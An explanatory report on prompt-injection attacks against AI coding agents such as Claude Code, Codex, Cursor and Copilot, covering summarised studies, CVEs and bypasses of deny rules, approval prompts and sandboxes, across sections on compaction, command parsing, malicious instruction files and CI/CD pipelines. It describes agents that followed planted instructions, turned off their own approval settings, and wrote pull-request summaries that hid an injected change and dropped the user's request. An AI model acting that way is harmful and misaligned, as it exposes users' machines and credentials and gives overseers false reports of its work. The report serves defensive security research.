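Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, did test Claude Code, using versions later than the leaked one and the newer Claude Opus 5.5. In all 100 automatic compactions they recorded there, and all 1,008 in Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Codex did well in the other study because it keeps roles separate when the summarising model reads the conversation, but it loses that distinction when it puts the summary back.

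This confirms one part of Zhou's argument, but there is less support for the part about instructions. In 20 live Claude Code sessions with simulated banking tools, Fei and colleagues planted an instruction to pay an attacker's account. The summary kept the account number in 19 sessions, but described the payment as an instruction the agent had declined.

The researchers replaced the instruction with plain data, a landlord's notice that listed the attacker's account for rent payments. Every summary that kept the account repeated it without a warning.

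The researchers measured the consequences with Progent, a research program that reads the latest user message and writes a list of permitted actions from it. In one test, the user first gave the landlord's real account and, after compaction, asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it worked from the summary, and in none when it worked from the user's own words. Using a stronger model in Progent reduced the rate from 91% to 59%. Neither Claude Code nor Codex uses Progent, so these figures measure how misleading the summaries were to a program that relied on them, not how often either product would have sent the money.

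Fei and colleagues also prove why better summaries cannot fully solve this. Consider a system that sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it permits an action based on a genuine record, such as a payment to the account in a real notice, and p_A the probability that it does so for an attacker's imitation. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the imitation is perfect, the right-hand side is 0, and the system must accept the false record at least as often as the real one. An injected instruction is easier to catch because genuine records rarely contain orders to an AI agent. In a software project, the nearest equivalent to the rent account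 might be a download address in a setup guide, which looks the same whether or not it is safe.

The wording of a summary still matters when the summary keeps the attacker's account or address. Among such summaries, Progent's list included the account or address in 349 of 536 cases without a warning word such as "suspicious" and in 7 of 230 cases with one. To check that the warning was the cause, the researchers added one cautionary sentence to otherwise unchanged summaries, and the rate fell from 61% to 39%.

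The confusion can also arise without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported in August 2026 that a summary had presented the agent's own plan as something the user had authorised. On 15 October OpenAI changed the Codex component that reviews risky actions so that it attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. The researchers gave both versions a doctored summary that listed a payment to the attacker as the user's pending request. The old version approved 5 of 33 attempts to make the payment, and the new one approved none.

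## How does an agent decide which commands may run?

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test proposes a one-line command that runs the tests and then sends the results to an outside address. The developer has allowed the test program and denied curl, a common program for moving data over a network.

The harness splits the line into its two parts and compares each with the developer's rules. The part that sends the results matches a deny rule, so the harness refuses the whole line. If no rule covered that part, the harness would show the line to the developer or pass it to an automatic reviewer. An approved line would then run, inside a sandbox if the developer had turned one on.

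| Layer | What it does | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Command parsing | Splits a line into the separate commands it contains | Code |
| Permission rules | Deny, ask about or allow each command | Code, using rules that users and administrators write |
| Human approval | Pauses until someone answers | A person |
| Automatic approval | Lets commands that look safe run without a prompt | Usually a model |
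| Sandbox | Limits what a running command can reach | The operating system |

The model can also decline to request a command, but nothing in the harness forces it to. Code that checks commands gives the same result however persuasive the planted text is, but it can contain mistakes, and most of the flaws below are such mistakes.

### Reading a line as the shell reads it

The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, lets people join several commands in one line, insert one command's output into another, and use quotation marks to change what a character means. A permission check has to divide the line exactly as the shell will. If the check treats the line as one harmless command but the shell splits it into two, the other command runs unreviewed.

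*Takedown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested how eight coding agents handled special characters in commands. Two agents asked the user whenever a line contained one. Four recognised only some special characters, and the other two did not check for them and relied on other approval settings. The paper does not name the products because vendors were still dealing with the researchers' reports.

One of the four also checked its list of approved programs incorrectly. It accepted any command line that contained an approved program's name, even if the line only mentioned that program. The fix is to identify the program that each part of the line will start and check it against the list.

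Claude Code had errors of this kind too. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes parsing mistakes that let a command pass as read-only and run arbitrary code. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded software flaw.) OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) describes another error that let a command skip the confirmation prompt. Debian's *CVE-2026-24053* describes a third that let commands write outside the project folder for users of one shell. To exploit any of them, an attacker first had to get text into the agent's context.

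Researchers found all three flaws before the leak of March 2026. Chester (2025) had also found another, CVE-2025-64755, by then. *An Evening with Claude (Code)* describes how he discovered it in one evening while looking for a way to make the agent run commands.

A harness can avoid many of these errors by asking the developer about every line it cannot fully interpret, but developers then face more prompts and may stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.98, of 9 April, both closed several gaps in the checks and removed needless prompts for some ordinary text-processing commands. Eight days later, Anthropic extended deny rules to cover forbidden programs launched by other programs.

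### A limit that turned a refusal into a question

According to Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), checking every part of a very long command made Claude Code's interface freeze. Anthropic's programmers set a limit of 50 parts, above which the harness asked the user about the whole command instead of checking each part. In a comment in the leaked code, they reasoned that "legitimate user commands don't split that wide" and called asking a safe default.

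Asking the user is a safe default for a command that would otherwise run unseen, but a weak one for a command that the harness would otherwise refuse. A line of several commands should get the strictest decision that any of its parts would get, but the limit always replaced that decision with a question to the user.

Adversa set a deny rule for curl and asked Claude Code to run curl. Claude Code refused and said the rule would apply whatever else the command contained. When Adversa then requested curl inside a command just over the limit, Claude Code showed a prompt and would run curl if the user agreed.

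Adversa's description of the rule as failing silently is only partly right. The prompt showed that the command had "too many" parts to check individually, but not that a deny rule covered one of them. A developer who had written that rule could reasonably assume that no forbidden command would reach a prompt.

The programmers assumed that hardly anyone types a command with more than 50 parts, which is probably true. But a model can easily write one, and a stranger's instruction file can prompt it to. In Adversa's scenario, a CLAUDE.md file lists dozens of plausible build steps for a large project, with a harmful one among them. An attacker could therefore influence whether a command exceeded the limit.

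The model itself refused some obviously malicious commands during testing, according to Adversa, as quoted by SecurityWeek. Adversa argues that instructions written to look like normal build steps could get past the model. That is plausible, but in both of the tests Adversa published in detail, the tester asked for the command directly. The tests therefore prove that the deny rule failed, but they don't show how often a planted instruction file would lead to a theft.

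A simple fix was for the harness to refuse any command above the limit. Another was to check every part against the deny rules first and limit only the slower analysis that follows. Adversa reports that the leaked code already contained a newer parser that checked deny rules first, but that Anthropic had not enabled it in public versions.

This case is poor evidence for Adversa's broader conclusion that vendors will skip security checks because each one uses tokens. The internal ticket Adversa cites was about a frozen interface, and Adversa itself says that matching commands against deny rules takes few resources.

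It is not certain that Anthropic has fixed the flaw. On 4 April Adversa added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" it in version 2.1.90, under the name "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". Anthropic lists a fix by that name in 2.1.90, but for the permission checks on PowerShell, the Windows shell, while Adversa found the flaw in the checks for Bash. No release note from 2.1.84 to 2.1.114 mentions the 50-part limit. Anthropic may have repaired both tools and described only one, but Adversa inferred that 2.1.90 fixed the flaw, and its note doesn't describe a retest.

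The leaked source almost certainly led to the finding. Adversa published on 2 April, two days after the leak, and cited a file, line numbers, a programmer's comment and a parser that was not running in the public product. The trade publication IT Brief attributes the discovery to researchers who examined the leaked code, and SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* also dates it after the leak. Someone could have found the flaw without the source, since any user who ran a long enough command would have seen the prompt, but they would have needed a reason to try such a command.

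Other bugs have weakened deny rules in similar ways. In Claude Code 2.1.98, Anthropic fixed a bug that made the agent ask the user for permission to run certain combined commands when it should have denied them. In 2.1.101, it fixed another that let an automatically run hook turn a denial into a permission prompt by returning "ask". Rapid7 describes a third-party add-on that checked only the first 500 characters of a command against its deny list, while Claude Code ran the whole command.

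More recent versions resolve some of these conflicts by refusing the command. Anthropic says that since November 2026 a broad deny rule has overridden a narrower ask rule set for the session. Users can also have Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise prompt them for approval. With that setting, Claude Code would have refused the command in Adversa's test instead of asking, but it would also block harmless commands that no rule allows.

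### Settings that acted before the user agreed

Human approval works only if the harness waits for an answer and the person understands the question. *Caught in the Hook* (2026), by Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point, describes three faults in Claude Code that each broke one of these conditions. All three involved settings stored inside a project. Storing settings there lets a team share one setup, but it also lets anyone who can change the project change the settings.

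One fault allowed a hook in a project's settings to run without a separate permission prompt. When a developer opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code displayed a trust dialog with a notice that it might execute files "with your permission". The researchers accepted the dialog, expecting another prompt before any command ran, but the hook ran immediately. Accepting the dialog had counted as permission to run the hook, although the dialog did not explain this.

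Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which also covered the commands that start MCP servers. The researchers then found two settings that automatically approve a project's MCP servers, and a project could include these settings in its own files. In their demonstration, the server's start command ran before they could read the warning dialog.

The last fault exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic. A project could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests, and Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user answered the dialog. A malicious project could therefore collect the key from anyone who started Claude Code in its folder. The researchers also showed that a stolen key could give access to files a whole team had stored with Anthropic.

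| Fault | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after a vague warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Advisory, 29 August 2025 |
| A project could approve its own MCP servers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 |
| Requests exposed the API key before consent | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 |

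All of these attacks worked because ordinary code read a setting and acted on it too early, so the attacker didn't have to manipulate a model. Anthropic fixed the MCP and API-key faults by making Claude Code get the user's agreement before it starts project servers or sends requests.

Check Point published the full account on 25 February 2026, almost five weeks before the leak. Donenfeld and Vanunu had found the relevant settings in Anthropic's documentation and noticed the exposed key while recording Claude Code's traffic.

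The hook repair is the weakest of the three because it still relies on a developer reading one dialog carefully before starting work. Adversa AI says that in its later TrustFall research, a single keypress in a cloned project was enough to run code outside the sandbox in four command-line agents. Anthropic has continued to reduce what project settings can control. In November 2026, for example, it stopped them from turning auto mode's server-side check back on after the user had turned it off elsewhere.

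### Approval by a model

Approval prompts interrupt an agent's work, so vendors have looked for ways to skip the unnecessary ones. One agent in the *Takedown* study had its model decide, by default, whether each command needed approval. The model wrote the command and a yes-or-no approval field in the same tool call. Lee and colleagues found that injected text could control both, so that the harness read the field and ran the command without a prompt.

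Claude Code's auto mode and the similar auto-review mode in Codex have a separate reviewer decide which commands may run, so if text misleads the agent into attempting a harmful action, the reviewer can still block it. But the reviewer also relies on judgement, which can be wrong. In July 2026, two researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated that material in an outside project could lead both products to run harmful code automatically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

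The demonstration shows that this can happen, but measuring how often auto mode fails requires different tests. Vendors also have to decide what the harness does when it can't reach the reviewer. In some setups, Claude Code used to fall back on a built-in classifier if Anthropic's server could not check an action. Anthropic changed this in November 2026 for users who have turned off telemetry or feature flags, and Claude Code now asks them or denies the action by default.

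### From a web page to a system action

An attacker rarely needs to defeat every layer. Lee and colleagues combined weaknesses into attacks that began with text and ended with an action on the user's machine. In one, the user asked the agent to fetch a web page that contained injected instructions. The agent followed them and edited a settings file inside the project, which it could do without permission because it was free to edit any file there. The new setting turned off approval for all tools, and the agent then ran the attacker's command.

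Each step followed the harness's rules, which treated the file that controls approval like any other project file. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the harnesses they studied in 2026. A harness can fix it by denying the agent write access to the approval file.

Another attack, on the agent whose model filled in its own approval field, used the name of a file inside an outside component. The name contained an instruction to mark the next command as needing no approval. The harness included the name in its list of the project's files, and the command ran.

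Rules about shell commands don't stop attacks that don't use the shell. In a third demonstration, instructions injected into an issue led an agent to read a secret key from a file outside the project. The agent then drew a diagram that included an image from the attacker's server, with the key in the image's address, so displaying the diagram sent the key to the attacker. A harness therefore needs permission checks on reading files, fetching pages and displaying outside images as well as on commands.

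Extensions can leave further gaps in the approval process. One agent let each extension decide whether its tools needed the user's approval. Lee and colleagues examined the ten most-installed extensions that supplied tools and found that seven did not ask for approval.

The researchers identified 15 security issues. Without the user's approval, they ran commands of their choice on five of the eight agents and took files from anywhere on the machine through four. They demonstrated these attacks on products from 2025, and vendors have changed their agents since. At the time, some vendors declined to fix certain reported behaviours, which they considered intended. The researchers say this was largely because a user has to start the attack, for example by asking the agent to fetch the page. By that standard, few indirect prompt injections would count as a vendor's fault, since most take effect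 only after a user gives the agent a task.

A sandbox can limit the damage after the other layers have failed, but only if it is running. One of the eight agents used an operating-system feature to block network access, which also blocked legitimate downloads. Claude Code could start without its sandbox if the sandbox failed to load. In March 2026, Anthropic added an optional setting that makes Claude Code exit instead. The following month, Anthropic fixed a bug that let some commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt.

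## Why do malicious artifacts look legitimate to developers?

Permission checks and sandboxes limit what an agent can do after the attacker's text has reached it. A developer might stop the attack earlier by noticing something wrong in the project, or catch it later in the agent's work. An attacker therefore needs the agent to follow the artifact's instructions and the developer to see nothing wrong.

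Developers and agents read the same project differently. A developer sees the text as an editor or website displays it. Most people open the files that seem relevant and skim the parts that resemble every other project. The agent's model receives the stored characters, including those in passages a person would skim. An agent will also work through a setup guide in seconds and run each command in it.

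Attackers can exploit this gap with text that people cannot see or with visible text that they mistake for routine guidance. They can also divide an attack into parts that look harmless until the agent runs them in order.

### Text that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character of text a number, includes some invisible characters. Some of these set the direction of writing or control how neighbouring letters join. An editor may not display them, but the harness can send them to the model with the rest of the file, and a model can interpret a series of them as words.

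In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack of this kind, which Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, named the "Rules File Backdoor". Rules files give coding assistants instructions, and developers often copy them from public collections. Pillar's researchers hid instructions in a rules file for the assistant to add a script from an outside source to web pages. According to SC Media, the hidden text presented the script as a security measure required by company policy and included an instruction not to mention it to the user. When the researchers asked for a web page, both Cursor and Copilot added the script and didn't mention it in their replies.

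A developer who opened the rules file in an ordinary editor would not have seen the instructions. The script was visible in the finished page's code, though, because the assistants wrote it in normal characters. The attack therefore worked only if the developer trusted the assistant's reply or checked only how the page looked in a browser.

Pillar informed Cursor of the issue in February 2025 and GitHub in March. Cursor replied that the issue did not come from a vulnerability in its platform. That leaves developers to check files themselves, but they cannot check text that their editor does not display. GitHub (2025) took a small but useful step on 1 May, when its website began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises readers to open such a file in an editor that highlights the hidden characters, as Visual Studio Code does by default, and to verify that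 the file needs them.

Someone who downloads the project and starts an agent may never see GitHub's warning. The harness could address the problem more directly by removing invisible characters from instruction files, or showing them to the user, before the text enters the context. This is the easiest disguise to defeat because each character has a fixed Unicode number that software can reliably detect. Pillar tested products from early 2025, so current versions may respond differently.

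### Text that looks like routine guidance

An attacker can also add a malicious order to an instruction file without hiding it. These files consist largely of orders to the agent, including commands to run before starting work, so one more does not look out of place.

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily agents acted on such orders. Its test program, AIShellJack, contains 314 attack payloads, each describing one action an attacker might want, such as searching for stored passwords or creating a user account. The researchers took the actions from Atomic Red Team, a public library of tests that organisations run against their own defences. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers removed words that revealed a hostile purpose and presented each action as a necessary step in ordinary development.

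The payloads were inserted into five rules files from a popular public collection, and each file was matched with a real project. AIShellJack opened the project in Cursor or Copilot, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran. Both products had permission to run any command without the user's approval. The attack success rate is the share of payloads for which the agent ran a command matching the attacker's goal. The rates below come from one project, written in TypeScript.

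| Product | Model in 2025 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper also reports 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, without explaining the difference. Across all five projects, the attack success rate in Cursor's automatic mode ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%, which is the source of the often-repeated 84% figure. Success also varied by type of action, from 93% for gaining initial access (a category with only three payloads) to 56% for sending data out. The rate for gathering information about the computer was 91%.

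The researchers ran each test only once and counted partial matches as successes. Two of them checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and agreed with 99% of the automated classifications, but found that about a tenth of the attacks counted as successful had not fully carried out the intended action. Vendors have since released several newer generations of models. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 products treated a stranger's rules file as binding, but its percentages don't estimate today's risk.

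Even those products did not follow every instruction. Liu and colleagues tested 20 of the payloads with five versions of the surrounding text. Three versions succeeded with 15 to 19 payloads each, and the other two with one or none. Success depended heavily on whether the surrounding text made the action seem part of the job.

The study did not test human reviewers. Liu and colleagues assume, plausibly, that developers may not read large imported files line by line. But a developer who did read one of these files would have found the whole instruction in plain English.

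Malicious files of this type also exist outside research. In their 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from public registries. Snyk found critical security issues in 13.4% of them, and 91% of the skills it confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. These figures don't show how many developers installed the skills or were harmed by them.

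### A change missing from the summary

A developer can read every file in a project and still miss a malicious instruction file, because the file may not exist yet. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a 2025 demonstration of this. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, built a small program that printed a greeting. For the test, the team also wrote a malicious dependency (a library that the program needed to run).

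The team asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex began the task in a fresh, isolated environment, where building the program also ran the library's code. The library used one detail of Codex's internals, a setting that Codex defines in its environment, to detect the agent. When it found the setting, it wrote an AGENTS.md file. It would not have written the file in a standard development environment, so a developer who tried the library there would have seen no sign of the attack.

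The new AGENTS.md contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the start of the program and to keep the delay out of the summary, the commit message and the pull request. Codex followed them. In a code comment, it also asked any AI model summarising the change to leave out the delay. The pull-request summary did not mention the delay.

This AGENTS.md contained explicit instructions to maintain secrecy and to put the file's authority above the user's requests, so anyone who opened it would have seen that it wasn't ordinary guidance. Codex treated it as part of the project based on its name and location alone. But the developer received a pull request with a summary that matched the original task.

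The attack was visible in the changed code. The modified program that NVIDIA published contains the delay and the comment but still prints the old greeting, because AGENTS.md also included an instruction to ignore the developer's request. Anyone who compared the changed lines with the summary would have found a change nobody had requested and seen that the described change was missing. The demonstration proves that the summary was false, but NVIDIA does not report showing the pull request to human reviewers, so it is unknown whether they would have missed the delay.

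NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the change would be visible in the diff, the line-by-line list of changes a reviewer can inspect. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significant risk beyond that of compromised dependencies and existing services for running models, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a malicious dependency already runs the attacker's code.

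OpenAI was right about this scenario. The malicious library was part of the finished program, so its author could have put the delay in the library. The delay would then not have appeared in the diff of the developer's own code, so the attack through AGENTS.md is easier to detect than one made directly in the library.

The reply is less convincing for dependencies that run only while a team builds or tests its software. Code from these dependencies normally stays out of the finished product, but a hijacked agent can write the attacker's change into the product's own source, where it remains after the team removes the dependency. A dependency might also edit the source directly, but the agent describes the edit plausibly and presents it as part of the requested work. OpenAI's comparison also doesn't cover someone who can only propose a change to AGENTS.md and has no code running anywhere.

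A harness could block this attack path by loading only the versions of instruction files that existed before the task began, and asking the developer about any instruction files that appear later. NVIDIA recommends security tools that protect AGENTS.md from unauthorised changes. Restricting the agent's write access would not have helped, because the library wrote the file. NVIDIA also suggests separate security agents to audit pull requests, but a comment aimed at a summarising model could also mislead an auditing model.

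### Parts that are harmful only together

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for investigating AI security flaws, built a project that could take over a developer's machine, although none of its files contained the command that would do so. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) divides the attack into three parts. First, the project's setup notes listed two ordinary steps, installing the required software and then initialising the program. Second, the program would not work until someone initialised it, and its error message included the command to run. Third, that command started a setup script, which fetched a value from an internet record the researchers controlled and ran it as a command.

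The researchers asked Claude Code to get the project running. It installed the software, tried to use it and got the error. It then ran the command named in the message, as a programmer probably would. The script fetched the hidden command, which gave the researchers control of the machine with the developer's privileges. The terminal showed only a line about initialising the platform and another saying the environment was ready.

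Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* correctly calls this a proof of concept. Hall and Engelbrecht report no victims and do not say how many times they ran the test or which permission settings they used. 0DIN runs a bounty scheme for such findings and sells a scanner.

The researchers claim that every file in the project "passes review" and that no scanner would catch the attack, but the project included a setup script that was obviously unsafe because it ran whatever text an outside source returned. A reviewer could reject the script without knowing what that text would be, and a scanner could search for the same pattern. The claim is true of the final command, which was not in the project and which the researchers could replace at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history.

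Each part had an innocent explanation on its own. Programs often require initialisation, error messages often suggest a fix, and setup scripts often download settings. A developer who typed the commands by hand could have been fooled too. With an agent, nobody has to open the setup script or even see the error, so a person has fewer chances to become suspicious.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will actually run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. A harness can show the scripts, but fetched text is harder to show because it may not be available until the script requests it, and the source can return something different the next time. The harness would have to pause the script at that point and hold the exact text for approval, or refuse to run fetched text at all.

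### How the developer's request changes the risk

0DIN's project became dangerous because Claude Code's task was to set it up. In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the requested task matters. They planted malicious code in 20 real GitHub projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. In the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.4 worked on the projects and could take any action without approval. The malicious code was in a build or test file, so the attack succeeded when the agent ran that file, even if it followed no text instructions.

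The agent's task was to install the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. The request was worded plainly or in one of three styles: chatty and vague, very short, or full of typos. The researchers derived these styles from 635 prompts posted on social media. The agent had ordinary skills, skills plus security rules such as a ban on running unverified code, or no extra guidance. The malicious code was either in the build or test file itself or in a separate script that the file called. Testing every combination on every project took 1,920 runs.

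Here the attack success rate is the share of runs in which the researchers' server received a system file from the agent's machine. The alert rate is the share in which the agent explicitly identified the malicious material, for example by warning the user or refusing to run it. GPT-4o classified the alerts using records of each run. In a sample of 192 runs, GPT-4o and human judges produced the same overall alert rate.

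| Task | Attack success rate | Alert rate | Task completed without theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Install the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

The attack succeeded more than five times as often when the agent ran tests as when it fixed a bug. (Zhu and colleagues report a 4.5-fold difference, which does not match their own rates.) The request to run tests also asked the agent to make sure they passed, so a request like "fix this failing test" is close to the riskiest case. Bug fixing was safer even though the agent hardly ever raised an alert. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent was less likely to run the poisoned test file directly when fixing bugs.

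The agent had often read the malicious code before running it. In the runs without skills or rules, it opened the poisoned file in 72% of test tasks and 86% of installations. When it had read the file, the theft succeeded in 51% of test tasks and 26% of installations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent inspects build settings but treats test files as equipment to use. That interpretation is reasonable, but the poisoned file was a build file in one task and a test file in the other, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the file.

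The wording of the request mattered much less, with attack success rates ranging from 20.5% to 26.5% across styles. Only the very short style differed reliably from plain wording, lowering the odds of a successful attack by 29% (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for this: that the agent explored more and discovered the poisoned files, and that it did less and never reached them. Their evidence favours the second. In the pair of runs they describe, the agent made 37 tool calls after the short prompt and 52 after the plain one. Agents given short prompts also completed fewer tasks overall. Very short prompts would therefore reduce the risk mainly because the agent does less work.

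Security rules helped the agent report attacks but not prevent them. The rules raised the alert rate from about 10% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate was 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% with no added guidance. Many warnings came after the malicious code had run.

Without skills or rules, the attack succeeded in 23.0% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.5, 7.7% on OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and 6.6% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Running tests was the riskiest task on all three, though only narrowly on OpenCode. The Claude Code result is weak evidence of resistance, because the paper's inventory lists no completed tasks in those 610 runs. Either the runs stopped early, which would have kept the agent from reaching some poisoned files, or the researchers' check for completed tasks did not work there.

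The AIShellJack experiments suggested that the developer's request hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues varied the request, between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded, even when the task was to rewrite the README file. The two studies are compatible because Cursor used the poisoned rules file whatever the task was, while a poisoned test file does nothing until something runs it. The developer's choice of task therefore offers little protection against a file the agent consults every time, but it can determine whether the agent runs a particular piece of code.

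### Which signs can a reviewer trust?

The agent's own summary is a poor check because the model that writes it has already read the attacker's instructions. In both the Pillar and NVIDIA demonstrations, those instructions covered the summary as well as the code. A second model's summary is better only if that model does not read the same planted text. The lack of a warning is also weak evidence that the code is safe, since Codex raised no alert in about nine out of ten test tasks in the poisoned projects.

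Passing tests can also falsely reassure developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Tests check the behaviour their author thought of, which rarely includes theft that leaves the program working normally. In a poisoned project, the tests themselves may carry out the attack.

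An approval prompt shows the command the agent requests, which may be as ordinary as running the tests or initialising a program. NVIDIA also warns that users who see many prompts may start approving risky actions without reviewing them. An attacker may not need a suspicious command, however. In another experiment with AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues used planted text to direct Cursor to write the harmful commands into a program's source code instead of running them in the terminal. Malicious patterns from the payloads appeared in the code in 277 of 314 tests. The commands would run when the developer next started the program, without a prompt from the agent.

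Reading the complete diff would expose that change, along with Pillar's added script and NVIDIA's delay. Version-control software produces the diff by comparing files, so nothing the attacker writes to the agent can remove a line from it. The reviewer has to read the whole diff in a tool that displays hidden characters and compare it with the original request. New files need a separate check because a standard diff omits files that version control is not yet tracking, as was the case with NVIDIA's AGENTS.md.

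A diff shows what changed in the project, usually after the agent has finished, so it protects the project better than the developer's machine. The attacks by 0DIN and by Zhu and colleagues could succeed without changing a line of the project. In those cases, it helps to read the setup scripts, build files and test files before an agent runs them, and to refuse any that run text from an outside source. The harness's log of commands can help afterwards, but in the 0DIN case it might show only the initialisation command, not what the script fetched.

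All of this assumes that people read carefully and understand what they read. A study of code review from before coding agents, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people careless. Researchers still know little about whether developers who examine an agent's code closely pay the same attention to the actions they are asked to approve.

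## What changes when the agent runs in a CI/CD pipeline?

In a CI/CD pipeline, an attacker can sometimes start the agent as well as plant text for it to read. Many projects have an agent review each pull request as soon as someone opens it, so a stranger who opens one supplies the text and decides when the agent reads it. On a developer's machine, the attacker has to wait until the developer gives the agent a task that leads it to the planted text.

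In a pipeline, nobody is at a terminal to approve commands, so the project has to decide in advance which ones the agent may run. A maintainer usually sees only the result, such as a comment on the pull request.

The runner may also hold credentials. GitHub gives each job an access token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets the agent read the project and post comments. The job needs an API key to pay for the model, and some runners also hold keys for cloud services. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

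Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action (a packaged pipeline step) that runs their agent on GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that mentioned the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mentioned the Codex Action and 1,600 that mentioned the Gemini CLI Action. Pipeline agents are common, then, but these counts don't measure how many of them a stranger can start. In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report from the security company Aikido, Daelman says that the Claude and Codex actions by default run only for people with write permission to the project. One setting in each action opens it to everyone.

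A project can also have GitHub hold each outside contributor's workflow until a maintainer approves it, but approval does not limit what the agent does once the workflow starts.

### Two triggers and a rule about code

A trigger is the event that starts a workflow. GitHub offers two for pull requests, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`, which treat contributions from forks differently. Most contributions from strangers come from forks.

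With pull_request, GitHub treats the contribution as untrusted code. The project can build and test it, but GitHub withholds the project's secrets, such as API keys, from the job, so malicious code can steal little from the runner. With pull_request_target, the job runs with the project's privileges and can use its secrets. This suits chores such as labelling a pull request, which need privileges but do not require running the contributor's code.

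The usual advice is therefore to use pull_request for any job that handles a stranger's code, and never to run that code under pull_request_target. A workflow can avoid running the code and still be exposed if an agent reads it. If a workflow uses pull_request_target and fetches the contributor's files only for an agent to read, the only programs that run are ones the project chose to install. But the agent may treat a sentence in one of those files as an instruction and carry it out with its own tools and the project's credentials.

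Daelman found the same gap in a Google workflow that sorted incoming issues. Google had passed each issue's title and text through environment variables, a standard precaution that keeps the shell from running the text as a command. The precaution worked, but the workflow then gave the same text to a model that could run commands.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that even pull_request protects less than maintainers assume, since a hijacked agent can write a misleading review or reveal its GITHUB_TOKEN without access to any other secret. Stealing the Gemini API key required pull_request_target, so they switched Google's workflow from pull_request to test that attack. Google documents this option with a security warning. They left the other vendors' GitHub workflows as published.

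The Claude and Codex results are harder to interpret because both pull-request workflows ran under `pull_request` and needed an API key, which GitHub would have withheld from a fork. The paper does not explain how the workflows got a key, or how they came to run for someone without write permission. The results are good evidence of what these agents do with a hostile pull request once they are running with credentials, but weaker evidence that any stranger could have started them.

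An agent without tools can still be a security risk, because the workflow may act on its output. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes attacks that reach the agent's prompt from those that continue through its output into a later script. For example, an agent with no tools might suggest a label for each issue. If the next step inserts that label into a shell command, an attacker who controls the label may control the command. The workflow can prevent this by accepting only labels from a fixed list.

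### How GitInject tested real pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues released GitInject in June 2026 and have revised it since. The program carries out prompt injections on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a new public repository, adds a workflow with its files and secrets, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then starts the workflow on an ordinary runner. When the job ends, GitInject collects the logs, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for the model use, so nobody else's project was at risk.

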